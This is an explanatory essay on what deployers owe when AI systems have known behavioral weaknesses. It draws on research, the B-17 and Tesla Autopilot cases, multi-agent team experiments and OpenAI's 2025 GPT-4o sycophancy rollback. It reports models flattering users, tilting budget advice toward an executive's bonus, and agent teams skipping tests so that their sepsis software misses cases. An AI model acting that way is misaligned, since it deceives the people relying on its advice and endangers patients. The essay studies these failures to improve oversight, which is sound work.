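# Deployers' duties when an AI system has known behavioral weaknesses

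## Deployers, known weaknesses and kinds of duty

Companies, public bodies and individuals deploy AI models that they know fail in recurring ways. A model may agree too readily with users, mishandle conflicting rules, or stray from its instructions during a long task. The question is what deployers who know of such a weakness must do about it, and in particular whether they must arrange the work so that the weakness is not triggered or does little damage.

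Suppose a company's managers run their proposals past an AI assistant before they commit money. After some months, an analyst reads the assistant's answers and finds that it approves nearly every plan the manager already favors. The company can change the workflow, warn the managers, or carry on as before. The workflow here means the model's instructions, permissions and limits, the checks on its output, and the people involved.

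So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, measured a closely related fault. They asked eight AI models how much a fictional company should spend on an investment, and varied whether the assistant reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. In half the runs, the chief executive would miss a $250,000 bonus unless profit rose slightly. When cutting spending would raise profit, the models recommended deeper cuts if the bonus was at stake, by 8.1 percentage points of the budget when reporting to the chief executive and 4.3 points when reporting to the auditor. The difference is statistically borderline, and three of the eight models showed no significant tilt toward the chief executive's bonus. A follow-up with fewer models found a clearer contrast. The assistant always reported to the chief executive, and the cuts deepened by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's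 own and by 4.2 points when it was a colleague's.

The company has some reason to keep using the system despite its known weakness. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in experiments that AI advice made people's decisions more accurate on average wherever there was a right answer. But the company can infer little from that average about the few decisions in which a manager is set on a bad plan.

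### Developer, deployer and user

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides responsibility for AI agents among three main parties. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or buying goods, in pursuit of a goal.) The developer trains the model and so sets its general capabilities and behavior. The deployer builds and operates the larger system around the model, including writing its standing instructions and connecting its tools. The user starts a particular session and gives the system a goal.

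One firm can be the developer, deployer and user at once. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI trained the model and ran the servers and tools behind it, which made OpenAI the developer and one of two deployers. The maker of the scheduling app was the other deployer, and the customer was the user. If OpenAI had also built the app and its staff had used it to book their meetings, no outside party would have been involved.

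Sources define "deployer" slightly differently. Suppose the company with the agreeable assistant bought it ready-made. For Shavit and colleagues, the vendor is the deployer and the company looks more like a user. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the vendor is a "provider" and the company is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority; purely personal use does not count. A more practical test is who decides the system's task, instructions, tools and checks. Vendor and customer may each decide some of these, and each is a deployer for the parts it decides. By this test, a private person who runs an agent on a home computer is also a deployer.

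Some of these decisions remain with the deployer. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for showing the evidence behind AI output, lists several that no technical specification settles, including which uses to prohibit, which outputs a person must review and with what authority, and how to investigate harmful outputs. Similarly, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, holds organizations that deploy agents accountable for what the agents do, even when several firms supplied the parts.

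Shavit and colleagues also show why the parties may dispute how responsibility is divided. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have denied the agent the ability to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose baseline practices for each party, so that after a harm one can ask who departed from them. They want at least one person or organization to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they leave open how to divide that accountability.

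### What counts as a known weakness

A known weakness, or blind spot, is a pattern of bad behavior that a model repeats under describable conditions and that someone documented before the harm in question. The condition that brings it out is its trigger. For the company's assistant, the trigger is a manager's stated preference.

A behavioral weakness differs from a missing ability. A model that cannot read handwriting fails on a handwritten page no matter who submits it. The company's assistant may be able to find the flaws in a plan but do so only when nobody in the conversation has supported the plan. If the good behavior returns once the trigger is gone, the model had the ability all along. This is why So and Imas call their question behavioral, since the models had the same evidence about the investment no matter whom they reported to.

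A known weakness is a systematic error, not a random one. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around machine-learned models, contrasts such models with the steel axles of a train. Axles break more or less independently of one another, so engineers can reason about them with probabilities. A vision model that spots obstacles on the track with 99.99 percent accuracy may still miss wheelchair users every time, and its high average accuracy does not protect them. Because the errors follow a pattern, a deployer can redesign the task around them, which would be impossible if they could occur anywhere.

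An outside attack requires someone who intends harm or mischief, such as a person who puts a sticker on the platform because the vision model will mistake it for an obstacle. Shavit and colleagues distinguish failures, in which the agent performs badly on its own, from vulnerabilities, which let an attacker subvert it, and abuses, in which someone uses it for harmful ends. Known weaknesses count as failures, although an attacker who learns what triggers one can trigger it deliberately.

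Three weaknesses matter most for deployers.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, give the example of a user who calls it bold and smart to put an entire savings account into high-risk investments, and a model that replies that the instinct is "spot on". Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user frames a problem. A developer that reports less sycophancy may have tested only one of these.

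An instruction conflict arises when a model receives two instructions and cannot follow both. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) gives the example of a company whose constitution forbids features that create psychological dependency, while its new investor demands maximum daily use. The weakness is in how the model responds, since it may choose one instruction over the other without telling anyone.

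Drift is gradual departure from the original instructions or standards over a long conversation or task. For example, an agent told in the morning to write formally to customers may be joking with them by late afternoon. This happens partly because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. When a session gets too long, the harness (the software that turns a model into an agent by supplying its tools, memory and permissions) may use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary and so loses any instruction the summary omits.

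### How a deployer comes to know

The developer is often the first to see a weakness, because it tests the model before release. Chen and colleagues point out that misalignment from training data currently comes to light only when someone audits the finished model. The developer may not tell deployers what it finds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent wrote that developers should tell deployers clearly how capable and robust their models are, "which they do not do". That is one person's view, but it is relevant to how far a deployer can use the developer's silence as an excuse.

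Public incidents are a second source. News reports and court filings show that a failure can happen, but seldom how often. Research provides better evidence of frequency, but it rarely tests the same model the deployer uses. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave four models a plan to relieve a "global loneliness epidemic", in which broad adoption was defined as 100 users in the first month. Three accepted the target and Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged it. Because this was a single scenario of its kind, the result gives a deployer good reason to test its own assistant but does not show how that assistant will respond.

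The deployer can still check its own logs. IMDA suggests tracking how often human reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, because a very low rate may mean that they are approving proposals without checking them. It may also mean that the agent is good, so someone has to read a sample. So and Imas describe a more direct check, which holds the task fixed, varies whether the person the assistant reports to stands to gain, and measures how much the recommendation changes. A company could run a small version in an afternoon.

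Inexpensive tests matter because lawyers recognize more than one kind of knowledge. FindLaw's legal dictionary defines actual knowledge as direct and clear awareness of a fact. Constructive knowledge is what a person using ordinary care would have found out. AMU Edge illustrates the related idea of notice with an escaped tiger. A zookeeper who sees the tiger outside its cage, or hears of it from a customer, has actual notice, and one who would have known if they had been doing the job properly has constructive notice. The South Carolina Bar's *§ 31-23 Premises Liability* (2016), a model jury instruction, has jurors consider whether a defect had existed for so long that someone using reasonable care should have discovered it. The West Virginia Legislature's *§46-1-202. Notice; knowledge* adds a case in between, in which a person has received a notification, and proper delivery can be enough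 even if nobody reads it.

None of these texts concerns AI, and courts may not apply them to it unchanged, but by analogy they classify the company's position fairly well. Once the analyst reports the pattern, the company has actual knowledge. If the developer's warning had sat unopened in a shared mailbox, the company would resemble the person who received a notification. If nobody had looked at the logs for a year while managers spent money based on the assistant's output, the case for constructive knowledge would be strong.

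### Kinds of duty, and to whom

Legal duties bind a deployer whether or not it agreed to them. The standard of care in negligence law requires a business to be as careful as a reasonable business in its position would be toward people it could foreseeably injure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that EU law also requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to follow the system's instructions.

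Contractual duties come from promises and are owed to whoever received the promise. The company owes its clients the service it sold them and owes the vendor compliance with the terms of use. IMDA advises deployers to settle obligations on security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment where gaps remain.

Professional duties come with an occupation, so an accountant who relies on the assistant still owes the client competent judgment. These duties can also shift responsibility between parties. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more of the responsibility, while the app's maker may bear more when the same agent is in a consumer app.

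Deployers have moral duties to everyone the system affects, including people with no contract and no legal claim. Suppose the assistant endorses a plan to close a viable workshop because the manager likes the plan. The workers may have no legal right to have the manager better advised, but a moral duty to them is harder to deny once the firm has found the fault and knows of an inexpensive way to reduce it. Without that knowledge, the firm could more plausibly object that managers have always had flatterers and that nobody thinks a firm owes its workers better advisers.

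### Five responses

The company's first response is to avoid the trigger, which it can do by having the assistant assess each plan without telling it who favors it. So and Imas tried a lighter remedy, adding instructions. When they added a sentence saying that the chief executive's bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, the tilt fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general instruction to start by identifying conflicts reduced it by about a quarter, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The added sentence seems to have worked because it drew on specific knowledge of the weakness. Where an agent has to follow a fixed sequence of steps, IMDA considers it more robust to build the sequence into the workflow than to ask for it in the instructions.

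If the trigger is bound to occur, the deployer can limit the harm by withholding permissions, capping the sums at stake and keeping actions reversible. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests before handing them to an agent. The agent handles password resets and other reversible requests, about 60 percent of the total, without an engineer.

The next kind of duty is checking the output. For another 30 percent of requests, the Dayos agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. Checks like this work better when they are independent. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so a second assistant that also knows the manager's wishes may approve the same plan. Human reviewers tire, and Shavit and colleagues worry that people who must quickly approve many actions will stop considering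 each one.

The fourth response is to warn people. IMDA treats it as a baseline that users should know what an agent can do and what they remain responsible for. A warning is weak as the only measure. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) argues that relying on users' AI literacy can make workers compensate for shortcomings that a better workflow would have removed, and that people placed in the loop often take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. A manager who wants a plan approved is also very unlikely to act on a warning that the system approves plans too easily.

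Finally, the deployer can decline to deploy the system, either for one task or altogether. The Dayos agent passes the remaining tenth of requests, such as security changes and releases of live software, to a person without acting on them.

### Four questions

Whether a deployer failed in its duty in a given case turns on four questions:

1. What did the deployer know, or what should it have known, before the harm?
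2. Could a different workflow have prevented the harm or kept it small?
3. What would that workflow have cost in money, time and lost usefulness?
4. Who was best placed to act?

The third limits the second, because some workflow can prevent almost any harm if expense and lost usefulness are ignored. Shavit and colleagues note that having the same model check everything an agent writes may double the running cost, and that pausing an agent until a person reauthorizes it makes it less useful. By comparison, hiding a manager's preference from an assistant adds almost no expense or inconvenience.

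The fourth question often has more than one answer. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades responsibility by layer, from the developer down to the end user. It considers a user who mentions a school shooting to a chatbot and then has it search the web for a particular high school's map and nearby gun shops. The interface's designer had cut the memory between turns and added no safeguards, so the paper shifts responsibility from the model's developer toward that designer. In the company's case, the developer could train the tilt out of the model for all its customers at once, but only the company can find out which of its managers stands to gain from which plan.

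## Industrial safety: redesigning the work around the operator

Pilots, machinists and drivers repeat the same mistakes under the same conditions, so long before AI, employers and manufacturers had to decide whether to correct the person or change the work. Safety engineers mostly chose to change the work, though their reasons apply only partly to AI models.

### The B-17's landing gear

During the Second World War, American B-17 bombers crashed on landing alarmingly often, although the aircraft worked as designed and the pilots were well trained. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the Army's aviation medicine laboratory, noticed that the landing flaps and the landing gear had identical switches, side by side. Flaps are wing panels that a pilot extends to fly slowly and retracts after landing. A pilot under stress who reached for the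 flap switch just after touching down could easily retract the wheels instead.

The best evidence for this diagnosis came from other aircraft. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts that P-47 fighters and B-25 bombers also had look-alike controls and too many such crashes. On the C-47 transport, the two controls were well apart and worked differently, and pilots did not pull up the wheels after landing. The comparison is imperfect because transport crews flew different missions from bomber crews. But if carelessness were the cause, pilots would have made this mistake in every type of aircraft, and they made it mainly in those with easily confused controls.

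Manufacturing constraints ruled out separating the controls on existing aircraft, according to UX Magazine. Chapanis instead put a wheel-shaped knob on the landing gear control and a wedge-shaped one on the flap control, so pilots could tell them apart by touch.

Stanley Roscoe, an aviation psychologist who wrote a history of the field, is more cautious than popular versions of the story, which tend to present it as the founding of a science. UX Magazine quotes him as saying only that it is "possible" these mishaps were the first aircraft design problem anyone solved with psychology. In his history, he does confirm the main point, that crews of the modified planes stopped retracting their wheels after landing. In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the same air base, showed that the problem went well beyond one bomber. They collected 460 accounts of errors with cockpit controls,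 and in about half of them the pilot had confused one control with another.

The new knobs worked without requiring pilots to be more careful. Calling the crashes pilot error was accurate in a sense, since a pilot did move the wrong control each time, but the only remedy that followed from it was telling pilots to take more care, and they were already trying hard to land safely.

### Design first, warnings last

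Safety professionals now rank remedies in a hierarchy of controls. The version that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health teaches has five levels. Suppose a blade in a workshop keeps cutting workers' hands. The employer can:

1. stop doing the job that needs the blade (elimination);
2. switch to a less dangerous tool (substitution);
3. fit a guard that keeps hands away (engineering controls);
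4. train workers and post rules (administrative controls);
5. issue cut-resistant gloves (personal protective equipment).

The employer should start at the top of the hierarchy of controls and move down only where a level is infeasible or leaves some risk. A machine guard still works when the worker is tired or in a hurry, whereas rules and gloves depend on each worker following or wearing them every time.

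ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, gives designers a similar order in three steps. The designer first makes the machine itself safer, for example by removing a sharp edge or reducing a force. The designer then adds guards and other protective devices for the hazards that remain. Information, such as warning signs and the manual, comes last and covers only the risk left after the first two steps. The standard uses this order because built-in safety is likely to last, while guards can fail or be bypassed and people may not follow instructions. A designer must not substitute a warning for a feasible change to the machine.

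A guard only has to stay in place to prevent an injury. Warnings do much worse because the worker has to notice the warning, understand it, remember it, recognize when it applies, and act in time. If each of these happens nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the warning works about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

ISO 12100 also requires designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use they did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behavior. The standard's examples include lapses of concentration, taking the easiest way to do a task, and pressure to keep the machine running. So a designer who could have predicted that workers would reach past a guard to clear a jam cannot defend the design by pointing to a warning in the manual.

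The general duty clause of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts a related duty on employers, who must keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees. To enforce the clause, the government must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have reduced it. An employer's own accident records can therefore be used as evidence against it.

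A federal appeals court set out the limits of this duty in *National Realty* (1973). A foreman had died while riding on the side of a loading vehicle, which the company forbade. The court held that employers must eliminate preventable hazards but need not guarantee that reckless workers will always follow the rules. It threw out the citation because the government had not shown what more the company should have done. Similarly, a critic of an AI deployer has to name a better workflow as well as the harm. The clause protects only employees, and only from physical harm, so it would not help a client who lost money on an AI system's bad advice.

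### Autopilot on unsuitable roads

Driver assistance is the closest precedent for AI deployment, because it pairs software with known limits with a person who must supervise it. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Engineers class it as a Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. Tesla develops the software and decides which roads drivers can use it on, so it is both developer and deployer, and the driver is the user.

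In 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S, in Autopilot mode, hit a truck crossing the road ahead of him, as Fortune (2017) reported. NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognize crossing traffic. Other manufacturers had the same problem, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, found no defect in the design of Tesla's crash avoidance system. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, but Brown was on a road with cross traffic. During 37 minutes of automated driving, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

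A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, which can include road type, speed range, weather and light. Tesla's software checked the driver's seat belt, the car's speed and whether there was a vehicle ahead before it allowed Autopilot to run. It did not check whether the road was suitable, although it could already identify the type of road from GPS and map data.

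In its 2017 report, the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems build in safeguards that limit their use to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked for a better way to tell whether drivers are paying attention, since a hand on the wheel is a poor sign of where someone is looking. Brown either did not know of the manual's warnings or did not follow them. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation.

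Under ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, the crossing truck is a triggering condition, meaning a specific circumstance that sets off hazardous behavior. The standard covers harm that occurs although no part has broken, either because the system's normal function is inadequate in some situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers list the triggering conditions they know, test for ones they have missed, and then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. The same idea applies to whatever triggers an AI model's known weakness. A deployer that knows the trigger can narrow the system's domain to exclude it, for example by ending sessions before they reach the length at which the model begins to drift.

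Tesla said publicly in 2017 that it would evaluate the recommendations and keep making clear to customers that Autopilot was not fully self-driving. It had already changed the software after the crash so that the timing of hands-off alerts depended partly on the road, but drivers could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were adequate. NTSB sent its recommendations to six automakers, and Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla maintains that NHTSA ultimately rejected those recommendations.

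NHTSA nevertheless investigated Autopilot over several years and concluded that its controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023). Tesla conceded in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a free software update that added controls and alerts, and about 99 percent of the cars had received it by January 2026 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). The update still did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads. NHTSA later opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes after the recall.

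In the recall, Tesla changed how two million cars supervised their drivers without anyone having to bring a car to a workshop. Most AI deployers can change a workflow at least as easily.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla's choices went before a jury in a lawsuit over a crash on April 25, 2019, after the NTSB report but before the recall. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot capped the speed at 45 miles per hour because the car was not on a highway, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

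The court's pretrial order lists the undisputed facts. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning about them. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse and did not significantly restrict his access. Tesla therefore had evidence of this driver's habit, in addition to a general reason to expect inattentive drivers.

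Tesla argued that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it (Fortune, 2025). It had good evidence. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

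The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, thought he had reached for the phone because he trusted the car to make up for his inattention. She also believed that the controls in the 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot before the crash and so prevented it. She acknowledged that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

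Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because drivers could turn on Autopilot in places it could not handle (Marquette Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

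Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The $19.5 million is 33 percent of the $59 million that, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury awarded Benavides Leon's parents. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

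In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla, according to Marquette Law School. The victims were bystanders who had agreed to no warnings and made no mistake, so the driver's fault did not cancel their claim. Many people affected by AI systems are in the same position.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Its appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) last updated its page on the case. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

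The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, makes the fullest argument on Tesla's side that is relevant to deployers. The plaintiffs had said that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was industry custom in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. It adds that no car of that year would have prevented the crash, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars stop for threats that aren't there and be hit from behind. It also warns that companies may decide not to add any safety features if those that add one then owe damages for not adding more.

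These objections are stronger for the braking system, which involved a real trade-off, than for the block on unsuitable roads. The car already lowered its speed cap when it was off the highway, so it could evidently tell the difference, and NTSB had recommended limiting the system to suitable roads 19 months before the crash. NTSB's 2017 report also mentioned a 2018 Cadillac that used a camera to track the driver's head, which shows that the technology existed but not that using it was an industry custom. Causation remains the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case, because McGee was pressing the accelerator.

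### When the model is the operator

In all these cases the operator was a person. When an AI agent writes code or handles customers' requests, the model is the operator and the deployer has the role of the cockpit designer.

Part of the analogy holds well. Like the B-17 pilots' errors, a model's errors recur under conditions that a deployer can describe, and general appeals for care do little to prevent them. The models So and Imas tested responded far better to a sentence naming the particular conflict of interest than to a general instruction. Instructions may deserve a somewhat higher rank for models than for people, because a model normally has its instructions in its context window at every step, at least until a long task pushes them out, while a driver may skim the manual once and forget it.

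### Testing remedies on teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests organizational remedies. It starts from an earlier finding that a team of agents may build a less safe product than a single agent running on the same model.

In their main task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and budget.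 Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases that their software caught.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a project manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

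The transcripts pointed to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real patient data, less likely to notice that it missed sepsis cases, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, but Srinivasan and colleagues observed the behaviors and did not assign them, so this does not prove that they caused it. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned task, and nobody had assigned the safety of the whole system to any of the coders, so they were not being careless.

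Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of reorganizing the team. They gave the agents a group chat, or had them review one another's work, with and without a focus on safety. They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, or required coders to report concerns to the manager. In another version, the manager named one coder safety lead, with authority to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work.

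A repeat of the experiment used software that recommends 50 news articles and measured safety as the share of articles that were not misinformation. The table gives each main remedy's gain in safety score over the unmodified team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
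| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead and the document worked reliably only when used together. The lead alone did almost nothing for the news recommender, although the abstract of *Aligning AI Teams* presents each as effective. The two seem to work differently. The lead got agents to test the whole system and fix it, while the document did not change how often they tested but probably made each coder more cautious about its own part.

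Review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making every coder responsible for safety did not reliably help either, although each could then fix problems in any part of the software. Giving that responsibility to one named coder often worked, at least on the sepsis task. All of these remedies were instructions of some kind, so for agents, whether one agent owns a duty or all of them share it may matter more than whether a remedy relies on design or instruction.

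Results from a third task were broadly similar. Teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and another model graded the proposals for ethics. With Opus 4.1, teams scored worse than a single consultant, but they scored better than the single consultant when an independent ethics lead with authority over the team was added. The gaps were smaller for most of the other models.

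The first option in the hierarchy of controls would be to eliminate the trigger by giving the whole job to a single agent, but the deployer would lose whatever speed or quality it wanted from a team. Adding a lead and a document keeps the team but involves a tradeoff between the two goals, because catching more sepsis cases meant spending more on treatment. A deployer has to decide how much safety it wants before it can judge whether a remedy has worked.

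### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a pilot's habits, a model's weakness may be fixable through retraining. The developer could then fix it for every deployer at once, which is a reason to put more of the duty on developers. But retraining takes time, may not work, and is beyond most deployers' control. Until a better model arrives, deployers can change the workflow as a stopgap, much as shaped knobs were a stopgap for aircraft that the factory could not easily rebuild.

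Models also change from one version to the next, whereas people stay much the same, and pilots can still tell a wheel from a wedge by touch. A group chat raised the Mythos Preview team's score on the sepsis task by 54 points but lowered the Opus 4.6 team's by 3. Mythos Preview's gap between team and single agent was largest on that task and smallest on the news recommender, at 3 points. A deployer that switches models, or gives the same model a different job, has to test its old safeguards again because they may no longer work.

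The third difference is that every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. This makes testing easier, since a fault in one copy is probably in all of them. But it also makes it harder to use one copy to check another, because the second may well repeat the first one's error, whereas a copilot seldom makes the same error as the pilot at the same moment.

Even different models tend to fail on the same problems. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 416 people with those of Claude Sonnet and Gemini on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. On 12.7 percent of all items, groups of three people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so human reviewers could in principle catch many mistakes that a second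 model would miss.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 36.7 percent when they worked alone and 20.6 percent when they chose from answers Sonnet had suggested. A different form of help from Gemini was associated with a similar drop. These comparisons do not establish that the help caused the drops, but they give deployers a good reason to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's answer.

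## Sycophancy: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Like Tesla with Autopilot, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it could not blame a supplier for the model or a customer for how it was set up.

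### The release and the rollback

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, describes the update as a combination of several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

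Before the release, automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who test each model by hand said that its behavior felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Despite the experts' concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later said was "the wrong call".

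OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

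OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems, including problems with deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### When OpenAI knew enough

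By Sunday, OpenAI had actual knowledge of the problem, and it acted that night. It is harder to say whether it should have acted before the release. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Earlier research had also found that people rating answers tend to prefer those that match the user's beliefs, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) recounts. So OpenAI knew of the weakness in general and had reason to expect that training on users' ratings would make it worse, but it did not know how sycophantic this update was.

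OpenAI could have paused the release for a few days to test for sycophancy, even though the experts' complaint was vague. A company that blocked a release over every vague complaint would ship very little, but a short delay would have done little harm here because users already had a working version. The A/B test could not replace this testing, because users would be expected to like a sycophantic model's answers.

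The blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on the longer account, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its experts. Its earlier decision to train on users' approval without measuring sycophancy seems at least as serious, because it left the experts with no numbers to support their unease. OpenAI had a duty to test for sycophancy as soon as it made that change in training. By the time the experts spoke up, at the latest, it also had a duty to hold the update back until that testing was done.

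### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training against a reward model makes a chatbot more sycophantic. If a user states a false belief and the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than corrections, light training makes the chatbot agree more often. Heavier training depends more on the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can have the same effect even when corrections score higher on average.

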